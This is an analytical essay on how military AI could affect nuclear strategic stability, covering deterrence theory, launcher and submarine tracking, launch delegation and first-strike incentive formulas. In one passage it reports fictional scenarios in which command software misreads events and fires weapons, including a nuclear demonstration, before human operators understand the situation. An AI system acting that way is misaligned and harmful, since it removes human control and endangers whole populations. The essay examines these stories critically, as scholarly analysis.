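# Modelling the effects of military AI on strategic stability, with institutions and budgets included

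## What strategic stability means and what a model of it must contain

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first or to build arms in haste, so that war could come only by deliberate choice. The idea took shape in the late 1950s, when American strategists feared that the United States and the Soviet Union might stumble into a nuclear war that neither wanted. Governments and scholars have since used it to judge missiles, missile defences and arms treaties, and now apply it to military artificial intelligence. They disagree about how AI affects stability, and much of the disagreement comes from what each analyst includes in the model. Most models, whether equations or plain arguments, treat a state as a single calculating decision-maker and leave out how it passes budgets and runs its armed forces.

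Strategists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to build up forces in response to a rival. Two states can have one kind of stability without the other.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Both kinds of stability rest on deterrence, which means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing him that he would lose more than he gained. In 1954, the strategist William Kaufmann called deterrence "a special kind of forecast", by which he meant a forecast of losses and risks. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the stability idea, contrasts this view with the economist Thomas Schelling's. Schelling thought the losses from a nuclear war would so far outweigh any gains that neither superpower would choose one, and he worried instead about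 a war starting by accident.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether small fears of attack could feed on each other until they produced an attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Schelling had trained on Keynesian models of the economy, in which a shock either dies away or grows, and Wilson argues that he applied this notion of stability to deterrence. By 1961 he was calling deterrence more stable the less it could be upset by "political and technological events, information and misinformation, accidents, alarms, and mischief". This broad definition covers bad information as well as dangerous weapons.

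Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, made this case in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He was responding to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even a dispersed and heavily sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack that such an arsenal could direct at it. An attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems, rather than its cities, is called counterforce, and it threatens the opponent's ability to retaliate.

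A calculation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) shows how the two interact. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles to survive an attack so that it can threaten to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the state owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire slightly more than 200. If it owns 400, the attacker must fire more than 800, or two at each. If it owns 800, the attacker must fire more than 2,400, or three at each. If better targeting raises the attacker's chance to 90 per cent, arsenals of the same size no longer deter. An attacker firing 200 missiles would leave the smallest force with about 20 survivors, and 800 would be enough against the largest, instead of more than 2,400.

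Schelling concluded from the original figures that a treaty capping both sides at a high number of missiles could be safer than one capping them at a low number. His example, which he called greatly simplified, shows crisis stability improving while both sides build more missiles. The same reasoning led him to a second paradox in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960). Weapons that can kill civilians but cannot reach the enemy's strategic forces do not tempt either side to strike first, so they may be more stabilising than weapons that can reach those forces.

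### Definitions that disagree

Strategic stability has no agreed definition. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's legacy, quotes the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton's observation that its proponents "have never actually been able to coalesce around a single definition". The narrowest definition covers only the incentive to launch nuclear weapons first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz defines it more broadly as a balance of power that two or more countries perceive as stable, counting intentions as well as capabilities. Others include arms racing, accidents or the general state of political relations.

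The choice of definition can change whether a weapon counts as stabilising or destabilising. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a medium-range missile, against Western Europe. American negotiators had earlier proposed mobility and reduced vulnerability as criteria of stability, and Soviet officials could fairly reply that the SS-20 met them. The missile was stabilising on a narrow definition, but it also helped to bring on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. An uncrewed submarine with nuclear missiles would also be stabilising on a narrow definition, because it could keep part of a small arsenal safe at sea for months. On a broader definition it could be destabilising, because it would have no crew who might stop an accident.

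According to the stability-instability paradox, two states that are each confident in their second-strike capability may be more willing to fight below the nuclear level, because neither expects the conflict to become nuclear. The same technology could therefore appear harmful if a model's outcome is the number of crises, but helpful if the outcome is nuclear war.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a deeper objection, that the whole tradition overrates weapons as a cause of war. The superpowers reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States held an overwhelming nuclear advantage, and détente broke down in the 1970s, after treaties had written mutual vulnerability into law. A model that contains only missiles and sensors would have trouble explaining either episode, though the essay does not blame stability for the breakdown, and two episodes could not prove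 that it was the cause. Such a model would also have trouble explaining why governments sometimes want less stability. To protect West Germany and keep it from building its own bomb, for example, the United States adopted a preemptive strategy that relied on counterforce.

### Which AI?

"Military AI" covers several different technologies. Image and signal analysis sorts satellite photographs, radar tracks and sonar returns. Decision-support software ranks options for commanders. Autonomous vehicles move, and in some cases attack, without a pilot. Cyber tools find and exploit flaws in an opponent's software, or repair one's own. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence or draft plans. Horowitz defines AI as work by machines that people used to think required human intelligence. He notes that any such definition has a problem, because once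 a program beats people at chess, people start calling it ordinary computing.

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, mostly software that follows hand-written rules. Machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in data, fails in different ways, and an opponent can sometimes fool it with doctored inputs. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, therefore concluded that the effect on stability could depend on the specific application. They meant its place in the nuclear enterprise, its design and interface, the training of its operators and the habits of the unit that runs it.

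An analysis therefore has to name one use of AI. The same pattern-recognition technique might help one state confirm a missile launch sooner and help another find mobile launchers hidden in a forest. A single answer to whether "AI" is stabilising would average the two effects. *Algorithmic Stability*, an account of wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides a modern force's battle network into five layers: sensing, processing, communicating, deciding and the weapons themselves. These layers are a useful way to place a system.

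### Five links from an algorithm to a war

Every prediction about how a specific military use of AI affects strategic stability involves five linked steps, even if the analyst doesn't list them: a technical advance, a fielded capability, beliefs about that capability, decisions in peace and crisis, and an outcome. Submarine hunting is a convenient example because a missile submarine that nobody can find is the purest form of second-strike capability.

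The US Office of Naval Research has run a programme called Task Force Ocean, which Horowitz describes as an effort to assemble ocean data and train algorithms to outperform people at tracking. If the algorithms succeed, institutions will already have shaped this first causal link, because an office had to choose the problem and pay for the data.

To follow submarines with AI, a navy also needs quiet underwater vehicles, long-lived batteries, a way to send messages through seawater and a great many sensors. Horowitz judges that fielding so many sensors would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. All of this competes for money with ships and crews. Budgets were part of the theory of strategic stability from the beginning. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and the first was steady peacetime operation "within feasible budgets".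 The others, in order, were surviving the attack, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, reaching enemy territory, penetrating the defences and destroying the target. He pointed out that a system which survives only at enormous cost will exist in small numbers and may then fail at a later hurdle.

Leaders act on what they believe about a capability, which can differ greatly from what the armed forces possess. In 1958 many people thought that a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and combat-ready at any moment. Wohlstetter found in the record of congressional hearings that the bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four per cent of the time, and that some of those in the air carried no bombs. He found a similar gap between forecasts of new weapons and the results. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million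 in 1957, and errors of this kind were almost always optimistic. Contractors have something to sell, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. With a submarine tracker, the belief that matters most may be that of the rival, who knows the least about it.

Governments act on those beliefs. In peacetime, a government that has doubts about its submarines can build more of them or let commanders fire without a further order. In a crisis, it may act sooner. More submarines need several years of funding, while changing launch orders needs hardly any, which gives a poor or hurried state a reason to change the orders, the riskier choice. CSIS used wargames to test the link between beliefs and decisions in isolation. It gave 29 experienced national-security professionals the same crisis and varied only what they knew about a rival's AI. In the opening round, CSIS found no statistically significant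 difference between the two groups' choices, though with so few players only a large difference would have shown up.

The last link is the outcome, but Horowitz says the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to assess empirically. An analyst must instead reason along the whole chain, and each step adds doubt. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of the four steps between the links should be only about 24 per cent sure of the whole chain, if the steps are independent.

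Horowitz argues that states with high confidence in their second strike have less reason to risk using AI in their nuclear forces than states that doubt theirs. If he is right, a state's confidence influences whether it fields AI as well as being affected by it, so the causal chain contains a feedback loop.

### One mind or many

The unitary-actor assumption is that a state chooses as one mind with one set of goals. Schelling's householder and burglar are unitary actors, and so are the two players in most formal models of nuclear crisis. The assumption lets an analyst write down what each side wants, work out each side's best move and see whether peace survives, without modelling how either state reaches its decisions internally. It leaves out forgotten instructions, the defence of favourite programmes and missed budget deadlines. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political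 scientist Graham Allison (1968), is the best-known account of what the assumption omits. It explains the 1962 crisis first through a unitary rational actor and then through two alternatives.

His first alternative starts from organisational routine. Governments act through large organisations, which limit leaders' options and carry out their choices by standard procedures. Wilson's history of the bomber force gives an example from before the Cuban crisis. The Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure in which bombers took off on an early warning, flew to a set point and went on to their targets only if they received a special order. The organisation saw this as a safety measure, but when its commander briefed the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own. The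 routine could frighten Moscow even though no one had decided to do so.

Allison's second alternative is bargaining among officials. A national decision results from a contest between people with different jobs and interests and unequal power, and it may match what none of them wanted at the start. *Theories and Models of Decision Making*, which is National War College course material, gives the usual shorthand that officials "stand where they sit". The SS-20 deployment fits this model as well as it fits any strategic explanation, because Soviet military chiefs who disliked the 1972 arms treaties pressed Leonid Brezhnev to deploy the missile. Not all historians have been persuaded by Allison. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper and found that it neither explained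 the Cuban missile crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the first edition.

The number of decision-makers in a model can change its result, as Schelling had noticed before Allison wrote. When he gave two rational players full knowledge of each other's chance of attacking irrationally, no spiral of fear appeared. Either the danger was large enough to make both attack at once, or neither did. He then replaced one player with a committee whose members had different thresholds for voting to attack and were absent at random. Each rise in the enemy's likelihood of attacking now raised the committee's own, and the spiral appeared. With a single decision-maker, he could produce the spiral only by adding a warning system that made mistakes.

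## Tracing how a military AI system could raise or lower the risk of war

Most predictions about military AI are causal-path arguments. The analyst starts with a technical premise about what a system can do, adds a behavioural premise about how governments will respond, and concludes that war becomes more or less likely. Of the five links from an algorithm to a war, the technical premise covers the advance and the fielded capability, and the behavioural premise covers beliefs and decisions. The method needs no equations, and a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

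Analysts usually also make assumptions about the organisation that has to buy the system, trust it, connect it to other systems and write the orders for its use, but few write these assumptions down. Perry World House (2026), the University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz directs, argues that AI's military consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". It also expects armed forces to absorb AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. If that is right, two analysts can agree about the technology and still disagree about the danger because they make different assumptions about the armed forces using it.

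RAND published a study of AI and the risk of nuclear war in 2018, before today's chatbots, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published one in 2020 and another, on escalation, in 2025. Horowitz cites all three and sets out arguments that AI could raise the risk of war and that it could lower it. He covers surveillance, uncrewed nuclear vehicles, the speed of conventional war, and early warning, where the standard example is the Soviet officer who disregarded a false alarm in 1983. He mentions command networks shared by nuclear and conventional forces only as a complication, but they are a separate path by which AI could affect the risk of war.

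### Following missile launchers on land

A mobile launcher is a truck that carries a ballistic missile and can fire it from many places. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, China and Russia keep part of their nuclear forces on such trucks, while the United States, Britain and France do not. The trucks survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are.

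Military AI could raise the risk of war if drones and satellites watched large areas continuously and algorithms combined their data fast enough to follow every missile launcher. A state that came to doubt its launchers would survive an attack would be tempted to fire them in a crisis while it still could. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) adds that, over a longer period, a state can also respond to better tracking by building more missiles, and its rivals may then do the same.

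The political scientist Paul Bracken thinks the technical premise already holds. He writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, together with hacked phones, computer vision, drones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. An insurer can work out from speed, location and braking whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison helps explain how a target can be tracked by combining many weak signals, but drivers install the app willingly, while a missile crew tries to avoid leaving such a trail.

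Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, found obstacles at every stage of the hunt. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get for about 30 per cent of hours over land. In a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, all four were visible at once less than one per cent of the time.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that building 21 of them and running them for 20 years would cost $66–95 billion. They would have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, and raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. Congress cancelled an early Pentagon radar satellite programme because of such costs.

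The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could provide persistent coverage. But each small satellite surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the CBO study, so the saving is smaller than the difference in price per satellite. A hundred small satellites would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion at 2007 prices for one large one, though they would pass over a given road more often.

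The algorithm must then pick out the launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Soviet roads carried hundreds of thousands of such lorries, and nobody could have told them apart from the missile vehicle in satellite images. A defender can also set up hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one, and generative AI could supply them with convincing traffic. Because machine learning depends on examples, it makes the attacker's problem worse if the defender never practises its full set of tricks in peacetime. The attacker then has nothing to train on and no way to find out whether the algorithm would work in wartime.

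Even a correctly identified launcher can move before a missile reaches it. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere on a 40-kilometre stretch of road, or, if it can set off in any direction, anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that could use other roads or drive off-road. The attacker could instead send the missile the launcher's new position during the flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead.

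The launcher path therefore holds only if sensor data passes from an intelligence agency to a commander and on to a weapon within minutes, and if the nuclear force accepts weapons that take instructions in flight. The American nuclear force has so far refused such weapons, and better image recognition would not remove its reason for refusing them.

Two wars with Iran have tested parts of the path with conventional weapons. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and Iranian salvoes shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in the next. American pilots had struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* attributes the difference largely to preparation, including years of intelligence work and drones smuggled into Iran beforehand. Iran's weak air defences also helped. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts*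 (2025), Israeli aircraft could strike launchers as they came out of their tunnels because nothing protected them from above.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning there. Sensing had improved on Iran's side too, though the American targets were easier to find than a truck hidden in a barn. FlightGlobal reported that a Chinese firm, MizarVision, posted satellite photographs of American ships and aircraft, and that Iran later struck some of the facilities and assets they showed.

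An Iranian launcher that left its hiding place risked attack within minutes, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), and many stayed hidden. After five weeks of strikes, American intelligence judged that about half of the launchers were intact, as Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israel estimated that 20 to 25 per cent were operational, a figure that excluded launchers buried or shut inside tunnels.

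A disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's launchers almost at once. The 2026 campaign fell far short of that, even with weeks to work and command of the air. The published figures don't separate AI's contribution from that of the aircraft, so they are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how much AI helps.

How a country deploys its launchers may affect their survival as much as the attacker's sensors do. CSIS used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate what would survive an American nuclear strike on China. Very few launchers survived if they were in their peacetime garrisons. If American surveillance kept improving, a larger force on high alert in the 2030s could be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads.

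China would therefore have good reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites could detect the preparations, even if they could not follow the launchers afterwards, and that an attacker might see a last chance to strike before the launchers dispersed. This is the most credible version of the path because it doesn't require tracking moving launchers. In calmer times, the same satellites could lower the risk of war by showing each side that the other's forces were where it expected them to be.

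### Following submarines at sea

For submarines, the technical premise is that sensors laid in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, will detect a passing boat and that uncrewed vehicles will then follow it. The behavioural premise is the same as for launchers, but a government counts on its submarines when it has lost its other weapons, so doubts about them would give it a stronger reason to fire early.

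Horowitz doubts the technical premise because of the demands on batteries, sensors and undersea communication. Satellites would not solve the problem. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable surface waves.

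These arguments apply to quiet submarines with an ocean to hide in. CSIS describes China's current missile submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. It expects that in a crisis, American and allied forces would confine them to protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. AI can make little difference to the vulnerability of a force that is already this exposed. It would affect stability more for a state whose submarines are safe today.

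Horowitz observes that tracking a rival's submarines may look attractive tactically, even though the overall effect is to weaken that rival's confidence in its second strike. A navy gets its money and promotions for finding submarines. Analysts who treat the tracking as a national strategy and those who expect restraint both assume, without saying so, that someone above the navy in the tracking country's government has weighed the tactical benefit against the effect on the rival's confidence.

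### Faster conventional war and looser launch rules

AI could increase the risk of nuclear war even if it is never connected to nuclear weapons. Armed forces want it partly so that they can act before an opponent has decided what to do, operating at what Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called "machine speed". Leaders on the slower side may fear that they will lose the war, or be killed, before they can make a considered choice about nuclear weapons.

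They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. This leaves less time to discover a mistake. Or they might delegate launch authority to commanders in advance, which puts the decision in more hands.

Horowitz replies that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 it agreed with China that humans must control nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp add that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

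The Soviet Union built something close to conditional delegation without modern AI. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A government may strongly want to keep control of launch decisions in peacetime, but less so when it expects an attack to kill its leaders.

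Much of the time pressure in an American launch decision comes from rules. The president may launch land-based missiles under attack only after satellites and ground radar have both detected the incoming weapons, and must give the order at least nine minutes before those weapons land. Fetter and Sankaran analysed a hypothetical Russian attack on the missile base at Minot, North Dakota. With an ordinary ballistic warhead, the president would have 14 minutes to decide after the radar confirmed the attack. With a hypersonic glide vehicle, the president would have two minutes, because the vehicle flies lower and comes into the radar's view later.

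The glide vehicle example is useful, though it doesn't involve AI, because nine of the twelve lost minutes come from waiting for the radar. The United States could recover time by accepting confirmation from a second set of satellites, but it would then be relying on infrared sensors alone. Horowitz points out that AI could also help, because an algorithm that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think.

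Nobody has observed this path, so its supporters often use fiction to illustrate it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with a Chinese autonomous vessel in 2030. Command software in Beijing classes the collision as deliberate and recommends countermeasures. Taiwan's software responds by automatically deploying coastal missile batteries, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In a second story, an American ship's AI system mistakes a reconnaissance flight by Chinese drones for an attack and destroys several of them. Chinese software recommends a nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before human operators fully understand the situation.

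Johnson presents the stories as a way to find routes to war that ordinary analysis might miss. They show that the steps can fit together, but they cannot show how likely those steps are. Both stories depend on armed forces having already allowed software to deploy or fire weapons without waiting for a person, including a nuclear weapon in the second story. This delegation is the most disputed part of the path.

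In a less dramatic version, people stay in charge. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm-generated menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. This could happen with just the kind of decision-support software that armed forces are already adopting, and it would satisfy every existing promise to keep a human in the loop.

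Horowitz also replies that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Most scenarios for using nuclear weapons begin with a conventional war that is going badly, so planners have long expected stress and short deadlines. Even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This answers the claim that AI creates a new kind of emergency, but it is less reassuring if defeat comes in two days when planners expected it to take weeks.

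The path also depends on the assumption that fear about conventional war will change nuclear orders. In most states, different people buy drones and write launch procedures, and those who write the procedures may not revise them just because the drone buyers have bought faster software. A frightened government could still change the procedures quickly.

### Nuclear weapons on vehicles without crews

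In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon. It is closer to a torpedo than a submarine, and in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed bombers with nuclear weapons.

The United States considered the same choice for its new B-21 bomber and decided against it. In 2016, Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for an aircraft that would carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons.

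The technical premise is that an uncrewed vehicle can stay in the air for weeks or at sea for years. The behavioural premise is that some governments will want that endurance enough to put a nuclear weapon on board, because they trust the software too much or doubt their existing forces. If both premises hold, the risk of accidental nuclear use should rise, because no crew could intervene.

Horowitz replies that such vehicles could make a small arsenal's second strike more reliable, and that most governments would reject a nuclear weapon they could not fully control. He calls Russia's interest in them "admittedly a large caveat".

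He attributes the contrast to different needs. Russia relies more on its nuclear weapons because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional war, while American leaders are confident in their existing forces. One system on each side is weak evidence for this, and other explanations also fit. Rand's preference is consistent with a concern for safety, but also with an air force's attachment to aircraft that its officers fly. The designers and shipyards that stood to build Poseidon may have helped bring it about, as Soviet military chiefs did with the SS-20.

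The organisational assumption is that an armed force will deploy a system it cannot rely on. Horowitz thinks this is unlikely, because "militaries want their systems to work" and the difficulty of validating AI is already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. His argument is strongest where a testing office can delay a programme and survive opposition from its supporters, and weaker where a president has announced the weapon before the tests are finished.

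### Conventional attacks on shared command networks

Some satellites, radars and headquarters, including American communication satellites, serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to attack satellites early in a war to weaken American precision weapons and missile defences. Fetter and Sankaran report concern that such attacks would extend to satellites with a nuclear role.

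In this path, AI helps a conventional force find and strike more of an enemy's command network, more quickly. The enemy loses part of its nuclear warning or communications and cannot tell whether the attacker intended it. It may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming and prepare its own. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) calls this kind of result inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other mistakes the act for something more serious. This can happen even if the targeting software works exactly as its designers intended.

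Shared networks also weaken one reply to the argument about speed, which is that war plans may allow for conventional defeat. Horowitz accepts that when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk.

Arms Control Today cites India's 2025 conflict with Pakistan as a case of one nuclear power attacking infrastructure connected to the other's nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed conventional and ended within days. One case cannot show that such attacks are safe, but it counts against any version of the path in which they automatically lead to escalation.

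Using many satellites could partly protect nuclear communications. The United States has relied on a few large communication satellites in high orbits. With a constellation of 30,000 small satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would always be high above the horizon at any point on Earth. An attacker who destroyed some of them would not cut off the nuclear forces, and the owner could launch replacements. However, if the constellation also carried commercial and conventional military traffic, every attack on that traffic would also be an attack on nuclear communications. Each attack would do less harm, but nuclear and other communications would be more thoroughly mixed. AI can also help the defender, and Scharre and Depp mention work on using it to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

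The path assumes either that the attacker's targeting staff do not know which parts of the enemy's network have a nuclear role, or that the software does not use what they know. A list of forbidden targets would block the path at that point. To compile one, intelligence officers would have to find out how the enemy's network is wired, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

### Different ideas of deterrence

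Each of these paths includes a prediction about how another government will behave, and analysts can easily base that prediction on what their own government would do. Zatsepina objects that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure. By her account, the doctrine also gives more room to coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than Western thinking does. According to CSIS, Chinese strategists hold that stability is compatible with a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, provided that China's forces could still retaliate after a full nuclear attack.

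These differences change what the paths predict. Better American tracking of launchers threatens what the Chinese conception requires. It should matter less to Russia if Putin accurately described Russian doctrine in 2022 as resting on launch on warning, because Russia would launch its missiles before the attack arrived. The path from faster conventional war predicts that frightened states will adopt launch on warning. Russia says it already has, so AI could change China's posture more than Russia's.

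Zatsepina worries most about software that applies one side's assumptions in a crisis. A system built on Western doctrine might classify a Russian coercive signal as preparation for an attack. It would do so quickly, and its users could not see how it had reached that answer. She accepts that AI could in theory steady a crisis by analysing a rival's actions faster and more accurately, but says this would require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which are seldom present.

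Her evidence is a close reading of Russian doctrine and official statements, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. People have misread each other's signals without computers, so the argument also depends on software doing worse than the analysts it assists. It further assumes that a state's official doctrine is built into its software, but the people who choose the training data and set the alarm thresholds are often contractors and junior officers, who may be working from an old manual or whatever data they could get.

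## Calculating the incentive to strike first

Causal-path arguments suggest that better tracking of missile launchers would tempt a government to strike first, but they don't show how good the tracking would have to be. Formal models of crisis stability are meant to estimate this by comparing what a government can expect from attacking with what it can expect from waiting. Most rely on the unitary-actor assumption.

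### The prize that would justify an attack

Suppose a government is considering a nuclear strike on all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the strike has a probability π of disarming the rival. If it succeeds, the government wins a prize V, such as control of a disputed territory. If it fails, the rival retaliates and does damage D. The strike costs I in either case. If waiting means peace, and peace counts as zero, the government is indifferent between attacking and waiting when

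πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Solving for V gives the smallest prize that would justify an attack:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

When the rival has a secure second-strike capability, π is close to zero and V* is very large. As π approaches one, V* falls towards I. Each extra unit of D raises V* by (1 − π)/π, so threatening heavier retaliation does less to deter a government that is confident of disarming its rival.

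Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this condition to contrast nuclear deterrence with the race to build artificial general intelligence, and credits the political scientist Robert Powell's work on brinkmanship. But brinkmanship is a rather different contest. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, assumes two states that can both retaliate, so neither can credibly threaten a deliberate all-out attack. Each can still take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control, until one side backs down. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. If both sides know which is more resolute, the less resolute one never escalates, so crises arise only when they are unsure.

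The formula for V* covers the case in which one side might be able to disarm the other, which brinkmanship models set aside. That makes it the better starting point for modelling AI that hunts launchers, but it is very simple. It treats retaliation by one surviving missile as being as bad as retaliation by all of them, and it gives the government no way to back down. Above all, it assumes that a government will be safe if it waits, so it leaves out attacks motivated by fear.

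### Twenty launchers

Whether AI can track launchers well enough is in dispute, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make nuclear missiles and submarines much easier to locate. The following example uses illustrative values that nobody has measured. A rival has 20 launchers. The attacker finds and destroys each one with probability q, independently of the others. A disarming strike has to destroy all 20, so π = q^20. Let D be 100 and I be 1.

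| Chance of destroying each launcher (q) | Chance of destroying all 20 (π) | Prize needed to justify an attack (V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 731 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 182 |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 3 |

Nearly all the danger comes from the last few percentage points of q. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would be a great technical achievement, but the attacker would still need a prize worth more than seven times the damage from retaliation. The smaller increase from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles π and cuts V* by a factor of about eight.

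Other weapons can make up for a lower q. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's missile defences stop four out of five surviving missiles, a q of 0.95 has the same effect as a q of 0.99 without defences. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) similarly concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode first-strike stability between the superpowers. An analyst who assessed a tracking programme and a missile-defence programme separately could find each harmless and miss their combined effect.

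### Adding the fear of attack

To include fear, let p be the probability that the rival will attack if the government waits, and let L be the loss from being struck first. Waiting is now worth −pL instead of zero. Attacking looks better than waiting once p exceeds

p* = (I + (1 − π)D − πV) / L

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defines it as how much worse striking first is than no war, divided by how much worse being struck first is than no war. A high critical risk is reassuring because a government would have to be very sure it was about to be attacked before it struck first.

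In the launcher example, suppose that L is 100 and that the government wants nothing from a war, so V is zero. With q at 0.95, it would attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 65 per cent. With q at 0.99, the threshold would be 19 per cent. Now suppose there is a prize of 20, which is too small at either value of q to justify an attack if the government has no fear of being attacked. The critical risk becomes 58 per cent at 0.95 and only 3 per cent at 0.99. It is so low at 0.99 because the prize is almost large enough to justify an attack by itself, so very little fear is needed.

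Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, made the same comparison qualitatively for late Cold War forces. He judged that striking first offered at most a modest advantage, while any nuclear exchange would be catastrophic, so only near-certainty of an enemy attack could justify a first strike. That conclusion depended on forces that could survive a first strike, and tracking as good as 0.99 would undermine it.

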